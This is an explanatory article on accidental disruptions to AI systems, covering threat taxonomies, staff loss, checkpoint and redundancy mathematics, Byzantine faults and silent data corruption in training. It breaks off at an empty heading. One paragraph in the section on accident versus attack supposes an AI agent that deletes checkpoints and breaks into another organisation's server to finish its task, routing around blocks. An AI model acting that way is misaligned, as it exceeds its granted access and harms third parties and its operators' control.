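# Hardware failures, loss of key staff and other non-adversarial disruptions to AI systems

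## What counts as a non-adversarial disruption

A *non-adversarial disruption* is a loss of service, correctness or progress that nobody intended as an attack on the system. AI systems depend on processors, buildings, electricity, networks, outside suppliers and people who know how the system works, and any of these can fail without an attack. For example, a language model might stop answering because its data centre loses power. A training run, the long computation that produces a model, might lose a day of work because a chip fails. A bank might be unable to retrain its fraud detector because the one engineer who understood it took another job.

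The effect of a disruption often doesn't reveal its cause. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists five possible reasons why a provisioning server, a machine that supplies other machines with their software and settings, has dropped off the network. A denial-of-service attack (a flood of hostile traffic) and a deliberate act by a malicious administrator are adversarial, while an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault and a power failure are not. In all five cases nobody can use the server, and if it was preparing machines for a training run, the run has to wait.

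Engineers call a defect a *fault*, the wrong internal state it causes an *error*, and the resulting wrong or missing service a *failure*. Suppose that one processor in a training cluster has a damaged multiplication circuit. The damage is the fault. It may have no effect for weeks, until a calculation uses the circuit and produces a wrong number, which is the error. If the run then crashes, or if the finished model gives bad answers because the wrong number spread through its parameters, that is the failure. Many faults never cause a failure, because a check catches the wrong number or later arithmetic makes its effect negligible. In *silent data corruption* (SDC), faulty hardware computes a wrong result without raising an error signal, so the job continues and nobody has a reason to investigate.

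Security specialists classify harm by the property it damages. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025), a report from the European telecommunications standards body, defines *confidentiality* as the assurance that only authorised people can reach information, *integrity* as the assurance that information and the methods of processing it are accurate and complete, and *availability* as an authorised user's ability to reach and use the system on demand. A power cut damages availability, and silent corruption damages integrity. An employee who publishes a private data set by mistake breaches confidentiality, but the system keeps running, so this accident is not a disruption. Lost progress is harder to classify. After a crash, a training cluster may be available again within minutes and hold no incorrect data, but still have to repeat ten hours of computation.

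*Mean time between failures* (MTBF) is the average running time from one failure to the next. For example, a server that fails three times in 3,000 hours of running has an MTBF of 1,000 hours. MTBF does not predict when the next failure will occur. Operators limit the damage from failures with *redundancy* (spare components that can take over) and *checkpoints* (saved copies of a training run's state from which the run can restart). With hourly checkpoints, a crash loses at most about an hour of computation plus the time to restart. Neither measure helps much if a flood also reaches the spare machine or the disk that holds the checkpoints.

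### NIST's four sources of threat

NIST uses "threat" to mean any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation through its information systems, including a situation that exploits a weakness by accident. NIST's guide divides the sources of threat into four types, which The Art of Service's *Threat Source and Event Identification*, a compliance summary of the guide, calls adversarial, accidental, structural and environmental.

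An adversarial source is a person or group that means harm, such as an extortionist who floods a chatbot's servers with traffic until customers cannot reach it. An accidental source is a user or administrator who makes a mistake, such as deleting the folder that holds all of a training run's checkpoints. A structural source is equipment, software or climate control that the organisation runs and that breaks down, such as a cooling unit that stops and causes the processors to shut themselves off. An environmental source is outside the organisation's control, such as a storm that brings down the regional power grid and the AI service with it. A broken air conditioner or backup generator is structural rather than environmental, because the organisation controls it.

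The adversarial type needs separate treatment because an attacker reacts to safeguards. NIST's assessors rate an adversary's capability, intent and targeting, which don't apply to a worn-out fan. They also describe *threat shifting*, in which adversaries notice a safeguard and change their timing, target, resources or method to get around it. For example, a second power supply protects against the next electrical fault as well as it did against the last one, but an attacker who encounters it may target the network instead.

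The guide's glossary defines the resilience of an information system only as the ability to keep operating under attack and to recover after a successful one. This definition leaves out hardware faults and power failures, even though the guide counts them as threats.

### ENISA's list for AI

NIST wrote for all kinds of information systems. *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, covers only AI and lists 74 threats in eight categories. Three categories cover hostile acts: nefarious activity, eavesdropping and hijacking, and physical attacks. Four cover accidental disruptions: unintentional damage, failures or malfunctions, outages, and disasters. The eighth, legal threats, ranges from missing data-protection policies to broken supplier contracts.

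Several of ENISA's entries describe non-adversarial disruptions. Under outages, ENISA lists the loss of the infrastructure that an AI system runs on and the loss of communication networks, which can delay decisions, hold up data streams or take whole AI systems offline. Under disasters, it lists earthquakes, floods and fires, as well as slower problems with heating, cooling and climate. Its malfunctions include missing documentation and the failure of a third-party provider, such as a cloud company or a firm that sells AI as a service. ENISA says the documentation problem tends to appear only over time. If nobody recorded why the developers chose certain settings and rejected others, later staff will struggle to find errors.

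ENISA's list of threats has two entries each for outages and disasters, and almost forty for nefarious activity. These counts reflect how many different ways of doing harm ENISA's experts could name, not how often each one happens. A single entry for "infrastructure outage" may account for far more lost hours than a dozen entries for rare attack techniques. ENISA also limited the list to threats specific to AI and referred readers to its other reports for clouds, networks and sensors.

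Some threats, such as the corruption of a data index, appear in more than one category because they can have different causes. An index is a small lookup structure that lets software find records in a large data set quickly. ENISA lists its corruption under nefarious activity, because an attacker can cause it, and also under failures, because a system crash, a lost network connection or a full disk can cause the same damage.

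### Where the departure of staff belongs

An AI project can stop because someone resigns, retires or falls ill, just as it can when a processor fails, but neither scheme clearly covers the loss of staff. In The Art of Service's summary of NIST's list, the accidental subtypes are mistakes by ordinary and privileged users, and the structural subtypes are failures of equipment, software and environmental controls. One could stretch the structural type to include staff loss, since NIST describes it as the failure of resources that the organisation controls, and the glossary counts personnel among information resources. But all of the examples are technical, and an organisation does not control whether an employee resigns in the way that it controls a server.

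More oddly, ENISA's scheme has no entry for the absence of people, although it lists them among an AI system's assets, meaning the things of value that need protection. Data scientists appear as an asset at eleven of the twelve stages of ENISA's life cycle. Every threat that ENISA attaches to people comes from something they do or allow, such as leaking data, misconfiguring a model, hiding information or misunderstanding a result. The closest entry is missing documentation, which often turns a resignation into a crisis, but a well-documented project can also lose its only expert.

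*A Taxonomy of Operational Cyber Security Risks* (Cebula and Young, 2010), from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), offers an older but better scheme. It borrows its starting point from banking regulation, where "operational risk" had long included people and procedures. It has four classes: actions of people, failures of systems and technology, failed internal processes, and external events. The class for people has three parts. Inadvertent acts include mistakes by someone who knows the right procedure and errors by someone who does not (engineers use "error" more broadly). Deliberate acts are fraud, sabotage, theft and vandalism. Inaction means that nobody does what the situation requires, for example because the right person is unavailable or does not exist.

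That last item covers the effect of a departure. The scheme puts the causes under failed internal processes, such as inadequate staffing, weak training, poor documentation and bungled hand-offs. Cebula and Young warn that a risk in one class can set off a risk in another, and losing a key engineer illustrates this. If poor staffing leaves one person with all the knowledge and that person goes, a routine software fault months later can become a long outage because no remaining employee knows how to repair it. The *Threats Catalogue* from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) lists "Absence of Personnel" as a threat in its own right, separate from the failure of devices and from "Attack".

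More recent work on AI has not closed the gap. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, criticises earlier lists for concentrating on malice and divides AI threats into nine domains. Three concern problems that need no attacker: biases, unreliable outputs, and drift, the slow loss of accuracy as real conditions diverge from the training data. All three are faults in a model's behaviour. The other six are misuse, poisoning, privacy, adversarial inputs, supply chain and theft of intellectual property. The 53 sub-threats do not include hardware failure, power cuts or the loss of staff, and the supply-chain domain covers attacks that arrive through a supplier but not a supplier's bankruptcy.

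Huwyler tested the scheme on 133 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, and could place every one. The scheme could still miss kinds of disruption that the database leaves out. Huwyler suspects that the counts for biases and drift are low because companies seldom disclose internal failures. Processor failures and resignations are also internal, so they may be underreported for the same reason.

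Part of the explanation is a division of labour. ETSI states that its report covers only problems specific to machine learning and leaves out those common to all hardware and software. The availability problems it lists for training are therefore attacks on the data, the algorithm or its parameters, and it omits runs that halt because a processor failed. The choice is defensible, since general standards already deal with hardware failures. But an organisation that works only from an AI threat list will plan for poisoned data and overlook problems such as a cooling failure.

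### Disruptions through the life cycle

ETSI divides the life of a machine-learning system into nine stages and ENISA into twelve. Six are enough to show how accidents differ by stage: data preparation, training, testing, deployment, maintenance and retirement. The examples below are typical, and several are adapted from ENISA's entries.

| Stage | Hardware | People | Suppliers | Facilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
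| Data preparation | A full disk destroys a data index | Labellers misread their instructions | A data provider changes or stops its feed | A network outage interrupts data collection |
| Training | A faulty processor halts the run or corrupts it silently | The engineer who chose the settings leaves no record of them | A cloud company cannot deliver the promised machines | A cooling failure shuts down the cluster |
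| Testing | A defective chip distorts the scores | The only person who understands the test suite falls ill | An outside evaluation firm closes | A power cut ends a long test |
| Deployment | Server failures reduce capacity | An operator releases a wrong configuration | The provider of the underlying model has an outage | A fire or network failure takes the service offline |
| Maintenance | Ageing sensors distort the incoming data | Nobody remaining knows how to retrain the model | A software maker ends support for a library | A flood destroys the site that holds the backups |
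| Retirement | The last machine able to run an archived model breaks | Staff who knew which other systems used the model have gone | A storage contract ends before the customer has copied its files | The building closes before the archive has moved |

The same fault has different effects at different stages. If a processor fails during training, the developer loses progress, though a recent checkpoint limits how much. In deployment, the failure interrupts service, and the operator needs a spare machine that is already running, because a checkpoint doesn't help customers who are waiting for an answer. A power cut is obvious at once, but the loss of a staff member may do no visible harm until someone needs what that person knew.

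### The boundary between accident and attack

NIST defines an attack as malicious activity against information or the resources of an information system. Whether a disruption is non-adversarial therefore depends on intent, which is sometimes hard to establish.

Careless insiders are the most common case that is hard to classify. ENISA counts employees and contractors as threat actors, whether they sabotage a training data set maliciously or corrupt it by accident. An engineer who knowingly skips a check to save time falls between the two, because the act is deliberate but the harm is not. Cebula and Young's category of deliberate acts covers only people who intend harm. That seems the right place to draw the line, and it puts the engineer's shortcut among the accidents. During an outage, nobody may know whether the insider meant harm, and repairs cannot wait until someone finds out.

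A supplier's commercial decisions are also deliberate. A company that withdraws an AI model from sale knows that customers' products will stop working, but its aim is to save money or sell something newer, so the loss is non-adversarial. Cebula and Young list supplier failure under external events. ENISA's nearest entry is vendor lock-in, meaning reliance on one provider without a realistic alternative, and ENISA doubts that this is strictly a cybersecurity threat. The judgement is harder if the supplier and customer compete, because ENISA also counts competitors as threat actors. A reasonable test is the means the supplier uses. Ending a rival's contract is a business decision even if it is hostile, whereas secretly disabling the rival's software is an attack, though the customer needs a second supplier in both cases.

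Disruptions caused by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by running commands and changing files on their own, are the hardest to classify under these definitions. Suppose an engineer tells an agent to free some disk space and it deletes the checkpoints. NIST defines adversaries as individuals, groups, organisations and governments. None of these intended the deletion, so it is an accident, whether one blames the software or the engineer who gave it too much access. Now suppose an agent breaks into another organisation's server because the files there would help it finish its task. No person intended this harm either, but the agent probes for weaknesses and tries another route when one is blocked. NIST calls this behaviour threat shifting, and it is the main reason for treating attackers separately from hardware failures. Judged by intent, the break-in is an accident, and the agent's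 operator should investigate it as one, but the server's owner has to defend against it as an attack.

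## Reliability theory: random failures compared with chosen attacks

When a processor wears out, the timing of its failure doesn't depend on how much harm the failure will cause. Reliability theory, the branch of engineering that predicts how often equipment fails, relies on this. Engineers can count random failures, average them and combine them with simple formulas. Some of these formulas give badly wrong answers for attacks, because attackers choose when and where to act.

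### Why larger jobs fail more often

Most large training runs are *synchronous*, meaning that each machine processes part of the data and all of them combine their results after every step. At Meta, this means that if a single server or GPU (the type of processor that does most AI training) fails, every machine has to restart from the last checkpoint, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026).

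Suppose that each machine fails at a constant rate of λ failures per day. The probability that one machine survives for *t* days is then e^(−λt). A synchronous job of *N* machines keeps running only while all *N* do. If the machines fail independently, the probability that all of them survive for *t* days is the product of *N* such terms, or e^(−Nλt). This is the formula for a single machine with a failure rate of Nλ, so the job's mean time between failures (MTBF) is 1/(Nλ), or one machine's MTBF divided by *N*.

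In a recurring Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or an average of one every 435 days for each server. They do not state how many GPUs each server held. If it was eight, which is common and matches Meta's research clusters, the job ran on 4,000 servers and stopped 9.2 times a day, or once every 2.6 hours. At the same rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers would stop about every 50 minutes.

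Salpekar and colleagues give a much shorter time between failures for 100,000 GPUs, at 18 minutes. They call this figure an estimate in one place and production data in another. It works out to 6.4 failures per 1,000 servers per day, nearly three times the rate at 32,000 GPUs. They do not explain the difference, but a 100,000-GPU job spans several buildings, and the longer network paths may add failures that smaller jobs avoid.

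The failure rate per server can also vary nearly threefold between clusters of the same design. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) reports 6.50 failures per 1,000 servers per day on one Meta cluster and 2.34 on another over 11 months, and suggests that heavier workloads may explain the gap. A job on 100,000 GPUs would fail about every 18 minutes at the higher rate and every 49 minutes at the lower.

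The division by *N* has held up better than any single value for the rate. Kokolis and colleagues found that it matched the data from their clusters well for jobs of more than 32 GPUs, up to about 4,000. They projected an MTBF of 1.8 hours for 16,384 GPUs and 14 minutes for 131,072. Their text also gives 7.9 hours for jobs of 1,024 GPUs, but their own formula gives 29 hours. The 7.9-hour figure would be about right for 4,096 GPUs.

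In *CPR*, Maeng, Bharuka and colleagues (2020) report the same tendency in the logs of 20,000 jobs that trained recommendation models at Facebook. Jobs with more machines failed sooner, and the mean time between failures was 14 to 30 hours. These averages are too short because they leave out the runs that never failed. Jobs also failed much more often just after they started, probably because users had set them up incorrectly.

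No real machine has a constant failure rate, since new machines fail from bad configuration and old ones from wear. This matters less in a large cluster, because the combined failures of thousands of independent machines of different ages look nearly random.

### How often to save a checkpoint

A job that stops every 2.6 hours can still finish if it saves its state often enough. If it saves too rarely, each failure destroys a lot of work, but saving too often takes up time the job could spend computing. Young (1974), in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, worked out the best compromise for mainframe computers at the aerospace company Martin Marietta, and engineers still use his formula.

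A short derivation gives the same result. Let *C* be the time for which the job stands still during each save, *M* the MTBF, and *T* the running time between saves. Saving takes up about C/T of the time. A failure comes, on average, halfway through an interval and destroys T/2 of work, and this happens once in every *M*. The share of time lost is therefore about

C/T + T/(2M).

A longer interval reduces the cost of saving and increases the cost of repeated work. The sum is smallest where its derivative, −C/T² + 1/(2M), equals zero, which gives

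T = √(2CM).

At this interval the job loses as much time to saving as to repeated work, and the total loss is √(2C/M). Maeng and colleagues start from the same sum but add terms for reloading and rescheduling the job, which do not depend on *T*. Young instead assumed that failures arrive at random, added up the expected loss over every interval in which one might fall, and dropped the terms too small to matter. In his example, an IBM mainframe job failed every 14.7 hours and took 15 seconds to save, and he recommended a checkpoint every 21 minutes.

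For Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs, with an MTBF of 156 minutes, the formula gives these results:

| Standstill per save | Best interval | Lost to saving | Lost to repeated work | Total lost before restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 39 minutes | 12.7% | 12.7% | 25% |
| 1 minute | 18 minutes | 5.7% | 5.7% | 11% |
| 5 seconds | 5 minutes | 1.6% | 1.6% | 3% |

The job in fact spent 95% to 97% of the elapsed time making progress that it kept, a share engineers call the *effective training time*. Its saves must therefore have stopped it for seconds rather than minutes. Kokolis and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for a job on 12,000 GPUs at their higher failure rate, which works out at an MTBF of 148 minutes. For that job to reach 90%, each save would have to stop it for only about ten seconds, or failures would have to fall by more than four-fifths.

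A five-second pause is realistic because large systems stop the job only for seconds and write the checkpoint in the background over several minutes, as *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) describes. The table slightly understates the loss with this method. If the background write takes four minutes, a crash during the write sends the job back to the previous checkpoint, so each failure loses an average of four more minutes of work. At an MTBF of 156 minutes, that adds about 2.6 percentage points to the loss.

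Operators rarely know their MTBF precisely, but a moderate error adds little to the loss. An interval twice or half as long as the best one increases the loss by only a quarter, for example from 11% to 14%. Because the interval depends on the square root of the MTBF, an operator would have to misjudge the MTBF by a factor of four to choose an interval that far off.

Young's formula assumes that failures are rare compared with the checkpoint interval, and it leaves out the time needed to restart. Daly (2006), in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*, developed a fuller model at Los Alamos National Laboratory. It allows for several failures in a row, including failures during a restart. If the job needs *S* hours of computing and each restart takes *R*, the expected total time is

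M × e^(R/M) × (e^((T+C)/M) − 1) × S/T.

The term e^((T+C)/M) is the average number of attempts that the job needs to complete one interval and its save without a failure. The restart time appears only in a factor that multiplies everything else. Slow restarts therefore make the job longer but do not change the best interval. Daly's approximation for that interval is

T = √(2CM) × [1 + ⅓√(C/2M) + C/(18M)] − C

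as long as *C* is less than 2M, and simply T = M otherwise.

For a one-minute save at an MTBF of 156 minutes, Daly's formula gives an interval of 17.0 minutes and Young's gives 17.7, a negligible difference. The refinement matters when failures are frequent. Daly simulated a job with 15 minutes between failures, five-minute saves and ten-minute restarts. His formula gives an interval of 9.1 minutes, compared with 12.2 from Young's. His predicted running time agreed closely with the simulation, while the simpler model failed completely.

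Large AI clusters are approaching these conditions. At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues needed up to ten minutes for each restart, even after much work to shorten it. If a failure comes every 18 minutes, a ten-minute restart leaves eight minutes, or 44% of the time, for training. Daly's model gives about 52% for the same figures with five-second saves, because a restart interrupted by another failure takes less than the full ten minutes.

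### Redundancy and shared causes

Checkpoints limit what a failure destroys, whereas redundancy can prevent the interruption altogether. Suppose a chatbot runs on two replicas, either of which can serve all customers, and each is down 1% of the time, or 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down at once 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of the time, or 53 minutes a year.

The calculation changes sharply if the replicas share anything that can fail. In a *common-cause failure*, several components fail at once for one shared reason, such as a power cut or the same faulty software update. Suppose that a tenth of each replica's downtime comes from shared causes. Both replicas are then down together for 0.1% of the time. Each replica's other 0.9% of downtime is independent, which adds 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.008%, to the time both are down. The total is about 0.11%, or nine and a half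 hours a year, roughly eleven times the original figure. A third replica would barely help, since the shared 0.1% would remain, and moving one replica to a different building or power supply would do more.

Reliability engineers call the shared fraction the *beta factor*. It is hard to measure because common-cause failures are rare in any one system, but Meta's training clusters provide examples of how they arise. A bug in the firmware (built-in control software) of storage drives made a growing number of them read-only, so they could no longer save data. In late 2023, a driver bug became the main source of job failures on one of the clusters that Kokolis and colleagues studied. Two replicas running the same driver would not have failed independently.

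Failures also concentrate in certain periods and on particular machines. On the less reliable of the two research clusters, the rate varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day. Kokolis and colleagues found 24 "lemon" servers there, which failed repeatedly but passed the routine checks. They made up 1.2% of the cluster, but 13% of each day's jobs used at least one of them. Young had noticed this pattern on his mainframe and blamed repairs that had not worked: "you think you have the cause of the failure fixed, but you don't". He still assumed random failures to keep the mathematics simple.

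When failures share a cause, dividing by *N* overestimates how often a synchronous job stops, because a power cut that stops fifty servers interrupts the job once instead of fifty times. But multiplying small probabilities makes a service that relies on spare replicas look far too safe, because the same power cut may also stop the spares.

Training jobs can use redundancy too. Salpekar and colleagues divided 98,000 GPUs in four buildings into 12 replicas, each holding the whole model and training on its own part of the data. When a GPU fails, its replica restarts while the other 11 continue. A repair takes ten minutes, but the whole job stops for only about three of them, which raises effective training time from 44% to 80%.

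These figures assume two corrections that the team had not yet retested at full scale. In the one full-scale test, the stalls totaled more than four and a half minutes, which would give about 72%. All 12 replicas also rely on the same connections and coordination service, so the design cannot make them fully independent.

### When someone chooses the time and the target

The checkpoint formulas assume that failures happen at random times. In the earlier job with one-minute saves every 17.7 minutes, a random failure destroys about nine minutes of work on average, because some failures come soon after a save and others just before one. An attacker who can see when the saves happen could crash the job just before each one finishes, which would destroy nearly 19 minutes of work each time and keep the job from ever making progress.

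Random failures at the same rate would do much less damage. In Daly's model, the job would still spend about 55% of its time on useful work, before subtracting the time lost to restarts. Saving at irregular times would not help the operator if the attacker could watch for each save.

An attacker can also weaken redundancy by choosing when to strike. If two independent replicas are each down 1% of the time, exactly one is running for about 173 hours a year. A random fault is unlikely to hit the remaining replica in those hours. An attacker can wait for those hours, for example by watching for announced maintenance, and then needs to disable only one replica.

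In a synchronous job, stopping any server stops everything, so an attacker gains little by picking one server over another. The storage that holds the checkpoints is a better target, because if every checkpoint is lost, a crash destroys the whole run instead of a few minutes of work. Accidents can cause a milder version of this problem. Kokolis and colleagues point out that file system trouble can make crashes coincide with saves, so that each crash destroys close to a full interval of work rather than the average of half an interval.

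Independence also fails because attackers can reuse what they learn. Suppose an intruder has a 1% chance of finding a way into one replica. If the other runs the same software, the chance of disabling both is also close to 1%, not the 0.01% that independence would imply, because both have the same flaw. The beta factor is then nearly 1. Running different software on each replica would reduce it, but would require maintaining two systems. Even then, an intruder who has stolen an administrator's password may be able to shut down both without exploiting a software flaw.

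### Agreement when machines stop or give wrong answers

Replicas often have to agree on something, such as which of them are up to date. The number of machines needed for this depends on how they fail. A machine with a *crash fault* simply stops. A machine with an *arbitrary* or *Byzantine* fault may send anything, including different answers to different machines.

Suppose up to *f* of *n* machines may crash. The others often cannot distinguish a crashed machine from a slow one, so they must be able to decide once n − f machines have answered. Two groups of this size could make contradictory decisions if they had no member in common. They always share at least n − 2f machines, so n − 2f must be at least 1. This means *n* must be at least 2f + 1, so three machines can tolerate one crash.

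With Byzantine faults, the groups must share at least f + 1 machines rather than just one, because a faulty machine may give each group a different answer and at least one shared machine must be working correctly. This requires n − 2f ≥ f + 1, so *n* must be at least 3f + 1. Tolerating one faulty machine therefore takes four machines instead of three.

Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved the limit of 3f + 1 in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980). Their later paper, *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), illustrated it with generals who must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them may be traitors. The limit applies even if every message arrives on time. With a commander and two lieutenants, for example, one lieutenant may receive an order to attack but hear from the other that the commander ordered a retreat. The first lieutenant cannot tell whether the commander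 sent contradictory orders or the other lieutenant is lying. If there were a third lieutenant, who was loyal, a majority vote would settle the question. The limit disappears if messages arrive on time and the generals can sign them with signatures that nobody can forge, because the lieutenants can then compare the commander's signed orders.

The replicas at Meta show why the type of fault matters. Before each training step, every replica reports the number of the step it is about to begin. The replicas with the highest number count as healthy, and any replica that has fallen behind copies its state from one of them. This works well if a replica stops or is late. But under this rule alone, a replica that reported a falsely high number would cause all the others to replace their own state with the faulty replica's.

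A chip with silent data corruption causes a Byzantine fault without malice, since it responds on time but sends wrong numbers. In one case that Salpekar and colleagues traced, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million. A timeout only detects machines that stop responding, so it cannot catch this fault. The operator also cannot find it by comparing the 12 replicas' results, since each replica trains on different data and their results differ even when all are correct.

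A faulty chip is still easier to deal with than a hostile person. Two faulty chips will seldom produce the same wrong number unless they share a design defect, so an operator can run a calculation on three chips and accept the majority answer, as long as the machine comparing the answers works correctly. Because this triples the cost, Meta uses a cheaper test. It runs the same training steps on different servers, with settings that make the results exactly repeatable, and looks for servers whose checkpoints differ. The test can find a chip that makes occasional mistakes, but it might miss a server under an attacker's control, which could calculate correctly during the test and incorrectly afterwards.

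### The dispute over probabilities for attacks

An MTBF forecasts future failures from a count of past ones. This usually works well enough for hardware, because the conditions that caused last month's failures mostly continue into this month. Even a forecast that is wrong by a factor of three, like the 50 minutes for 100,000 GPUs, gives a usable checkpoint interval, and the operator can correct it after a day of running.

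A count of past attacks is much weaker evidence. A company that has suffered none in ten years may have good defences, but it may also have had nothing that attackers wanted, or a serious flaw that nobody has found yet. If someone publishes that flaw tomorrow, the attack-free decade will not help predict what happens in the next week. The count also changes when a new defence sends attackers elsewhere, which is called threat shifting.

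After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American agencies had to divide money among many possible targets. Several of their methods used the formula *risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence*. Threat is the probability that someone attacks a target in a given period, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the expected loss if it does. In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks*, Cox (2008) argued that the product can mislead people who use it to set priorities.

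An invented example shows the problem. A company has two identical data centres. It estimates a 20% chance each year that one of them will be attacked, and assigns each a threat of 10%. An attack has a 90% chance of success, and a successful one costs $10 million. The formula gives a risk of $0.9 million a year for each site, or $1.8 million in total. The company then strengthens the first site, cutting an attack's chance of success there to 10%. The calculated risk falls to $0.1 million a year for that site and $1 million in total, so the work appears to save $0.8 million a year.

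But if attackers can see the improvement, they will attack the second site instead. The threat there rises to 20%, and the total stays at $1.8 million. Strengthening both sites would reduce the total to $0.2 million. The formula values the two improvements equally, although the first saves nothing on its own and the second then saves $1.6 million.

Cox argued in general terms that the three factors are correlated, because attackers prefer targets that are weak and valuable. Multiplying separate estimates therefore gives the wrong result. The total risk is not simply the sum of the risks to each target, and ranking targets by score does not show where to spend money. Cox also considered the estimates subjective and ambiguous. He proposed explicitly modelling how attackers would respond to each possible defence.

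Analysts who still estimate probabilities for attacks accept that attackers adapt. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) argued in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* that no single method was likely to be sufficient, and kept probabilistic analysis as one of several. On this view, a probability can express how strongly informed people expect an event, even without a long record of similar events. It can also depend on the defences. In the example, an analyst who estimated the threat to each site under each possible set of defences would see that strengthening only the first site achieves nothing.

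Defenders of probabilities can also reply that modelling the attacker requires guesses too. To work out an attacker's best move, the analyst has to assume what the attacker wants, knows and can do. An extortionist and a foreign government would choose different targets, and a company that doesn't know which it will face has to assign a probability to each. A company that spends its budget on guards instead of generators has also judged which danger is more likely, and colleagues can challenge that judgement more easily if someone has written it down as a number.

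Some attacks are common enough to forecast from past counts. Criminals run programs that search the whole internet for known flaws, regardless of who owns the machines, and a company can record these attempts and forecast next month's number much as it forecasts disk failures. Past counts are least useful for predicting rare attacks by people who have studied one particular system.

Cox's objection to the fixed product therefore seems right, but it doesn't rule out probabilities that change with the defences. The harder problem is checking them. In an afternoon, Meta could test its figure of one failure every 18 minutes, but testing an estimate that a targeted attack has a 2% chance of happening each year would take decades, and by then the attackers and the system will both have changed.

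One way around this is to measure how well a system resists attack instead of predicting how often attacks will come. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) applies reliability engineering to AI and lists both accidents and attacks as failures. It proposes measures such as uptime and mean time between failures for computing hardware, and security audits and tests with deliberately hostile inputs for attacks on a model. An organisation can repeat these audits and tests whenever the system or its defences change.

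## Fault-injection experiments on AI training and inference

Reliability theory predicts how often a large job will stop, but not what happens to a model when a chip produces a wrong number and the job continues. Researchers study this problem, called silent data corruption (SDC), with two kinds of experiment.

Researchers can study how hardware faults affect AI training and inference by running the same job on a machine known to be defective and on a healthy one. This method uses real faults, but defective machines are scarce, and researchers cannot control where or when a fault occurs. In *fault injection*, they instead run the job on healthy hardware and deliberately change some of the numbers in the computation. They can choose the place, time and size of each error and repeat the run thousands of times, but the errors may not resemble those of a defective chip.

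### Training on defective machines

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) used 15 servers that had failed a cloud company's tests for SDC. One of these tests is a short training run whose results the company compares with stored correct values. Some of the servers had passed at first and failed only after customers had used them for training.

Repeating a training run usually gives slightly different results, because processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. Ma and colleagues used a compiler that fixes the order of every instruction, so any two healthy servers produced identical results. The researchers paired each defective server with a healthy one, and any difference between the two servers' results had to come from the defect.

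Each training step has a *forward pass*, in which the model makes predictions, and a *backward pass*, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the prediction error. The *optimiser* then uses the results of the backward pass, called *gradients*, to adjust the parameters. Ma and colleagues measured the damage to a single computation, to a single optimiser step and to training over a longer period.

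To measure errors in single computations, the researchers compared the numbers from a healthy server and a defective one after every block of a 16-layer language model. They then copied the healthy server's numbers over the defective one's so that errors could not build up. Twelve of the 15 defective servers produced wrong numbers. On the worst, 2.9% of the numbers from the forward pass through the attention blocks were wrong, while on another it was about one in 15 billion. The errors came in bursts. On one server, the largest error in the backward pass was trillions of times the correct value.

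To study single optimiser steps, Ma and colleagues let each server finish a whole step before correcting the defective one. The error in the gradients was small, at most 5.1% of their size on the worst server and below 2% on 12 of the 15. The three servers that had made no errors in the earlier experiment now made some, although the effect on one of them was extremely small. Another server, which had rarely made errors in 4,000 steps, now made them in every step. The constant copying in the earlier experiment probably kept the processors less busy, and some defects appear only under heavy load. That experiment's measurements, the most detailed, therefore understate how often these servers make errors.

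Over a longer period without corrections, the *loss* (the measure of prediction error that training reduces) looked almost the same on all the servers, but the parameters drifted steadily away from those of the healthy run. One server made no error until step 450, and its model then began to drift quickly. Most of the models drifted at similar speeds, although some servers made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues concluded that an error only causes a small initial difference, which training itself then widens.

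A defective server can change the course of training without producing a worse model. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an existing language model, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. On CosmosQA, which tests reading comprehension, the model trained on the healthy server scored 90.8%, and most of those trained on defective servers scored about 90%. Shuffling the training data differently on the healthy server changed more of the answers than most of the defects did.

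On one server, however, the loss jumped shortly before the end of the CosmosQA training, and the finished model scored 0%. Two other servers had similar jumps in the middle of the run but recovered. The first server also produced normal models for two of the other question sets, so good results on one task are weak evidence that a machine is safe for the next.

Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025), in *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, looked for conditions that make damage from this corruption more likely. They trained the same model on 12 defective servers with different learning rates, which control how far each step moves the parameters. At a moderate rate, none of the servers ended with a loss more than 0.5% above the healthy server's. At ten times that rate, five did, and one run diverged, meaning its loss rose and did not come back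 down. The higher rate also gave the healthy server its lowest loss, so an operator who lowers the rate to limit the damage may end up with a higher loss.

Much of this damage arose early in training. When Pei and colleagues started from a checkpoint that a healthy server had saved after 2,000 steps, the same high learning rate raised the worst loss by only 0.05%. Model size also mattered. One server made no errors on the standard model, but on a model with wider layers it produced "not a number" (NaN), the result of an undefined calculation. Skipping the affected steps did not stop the run from diverging.

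These experiments have the great advantage of studying real defects, but they used at most 27 servers, and each server trained a whole model by itself. In a cluster of thousands of machines, one defective machine would contribute only a small part of each training step.

### Inserting errors into a healthy run

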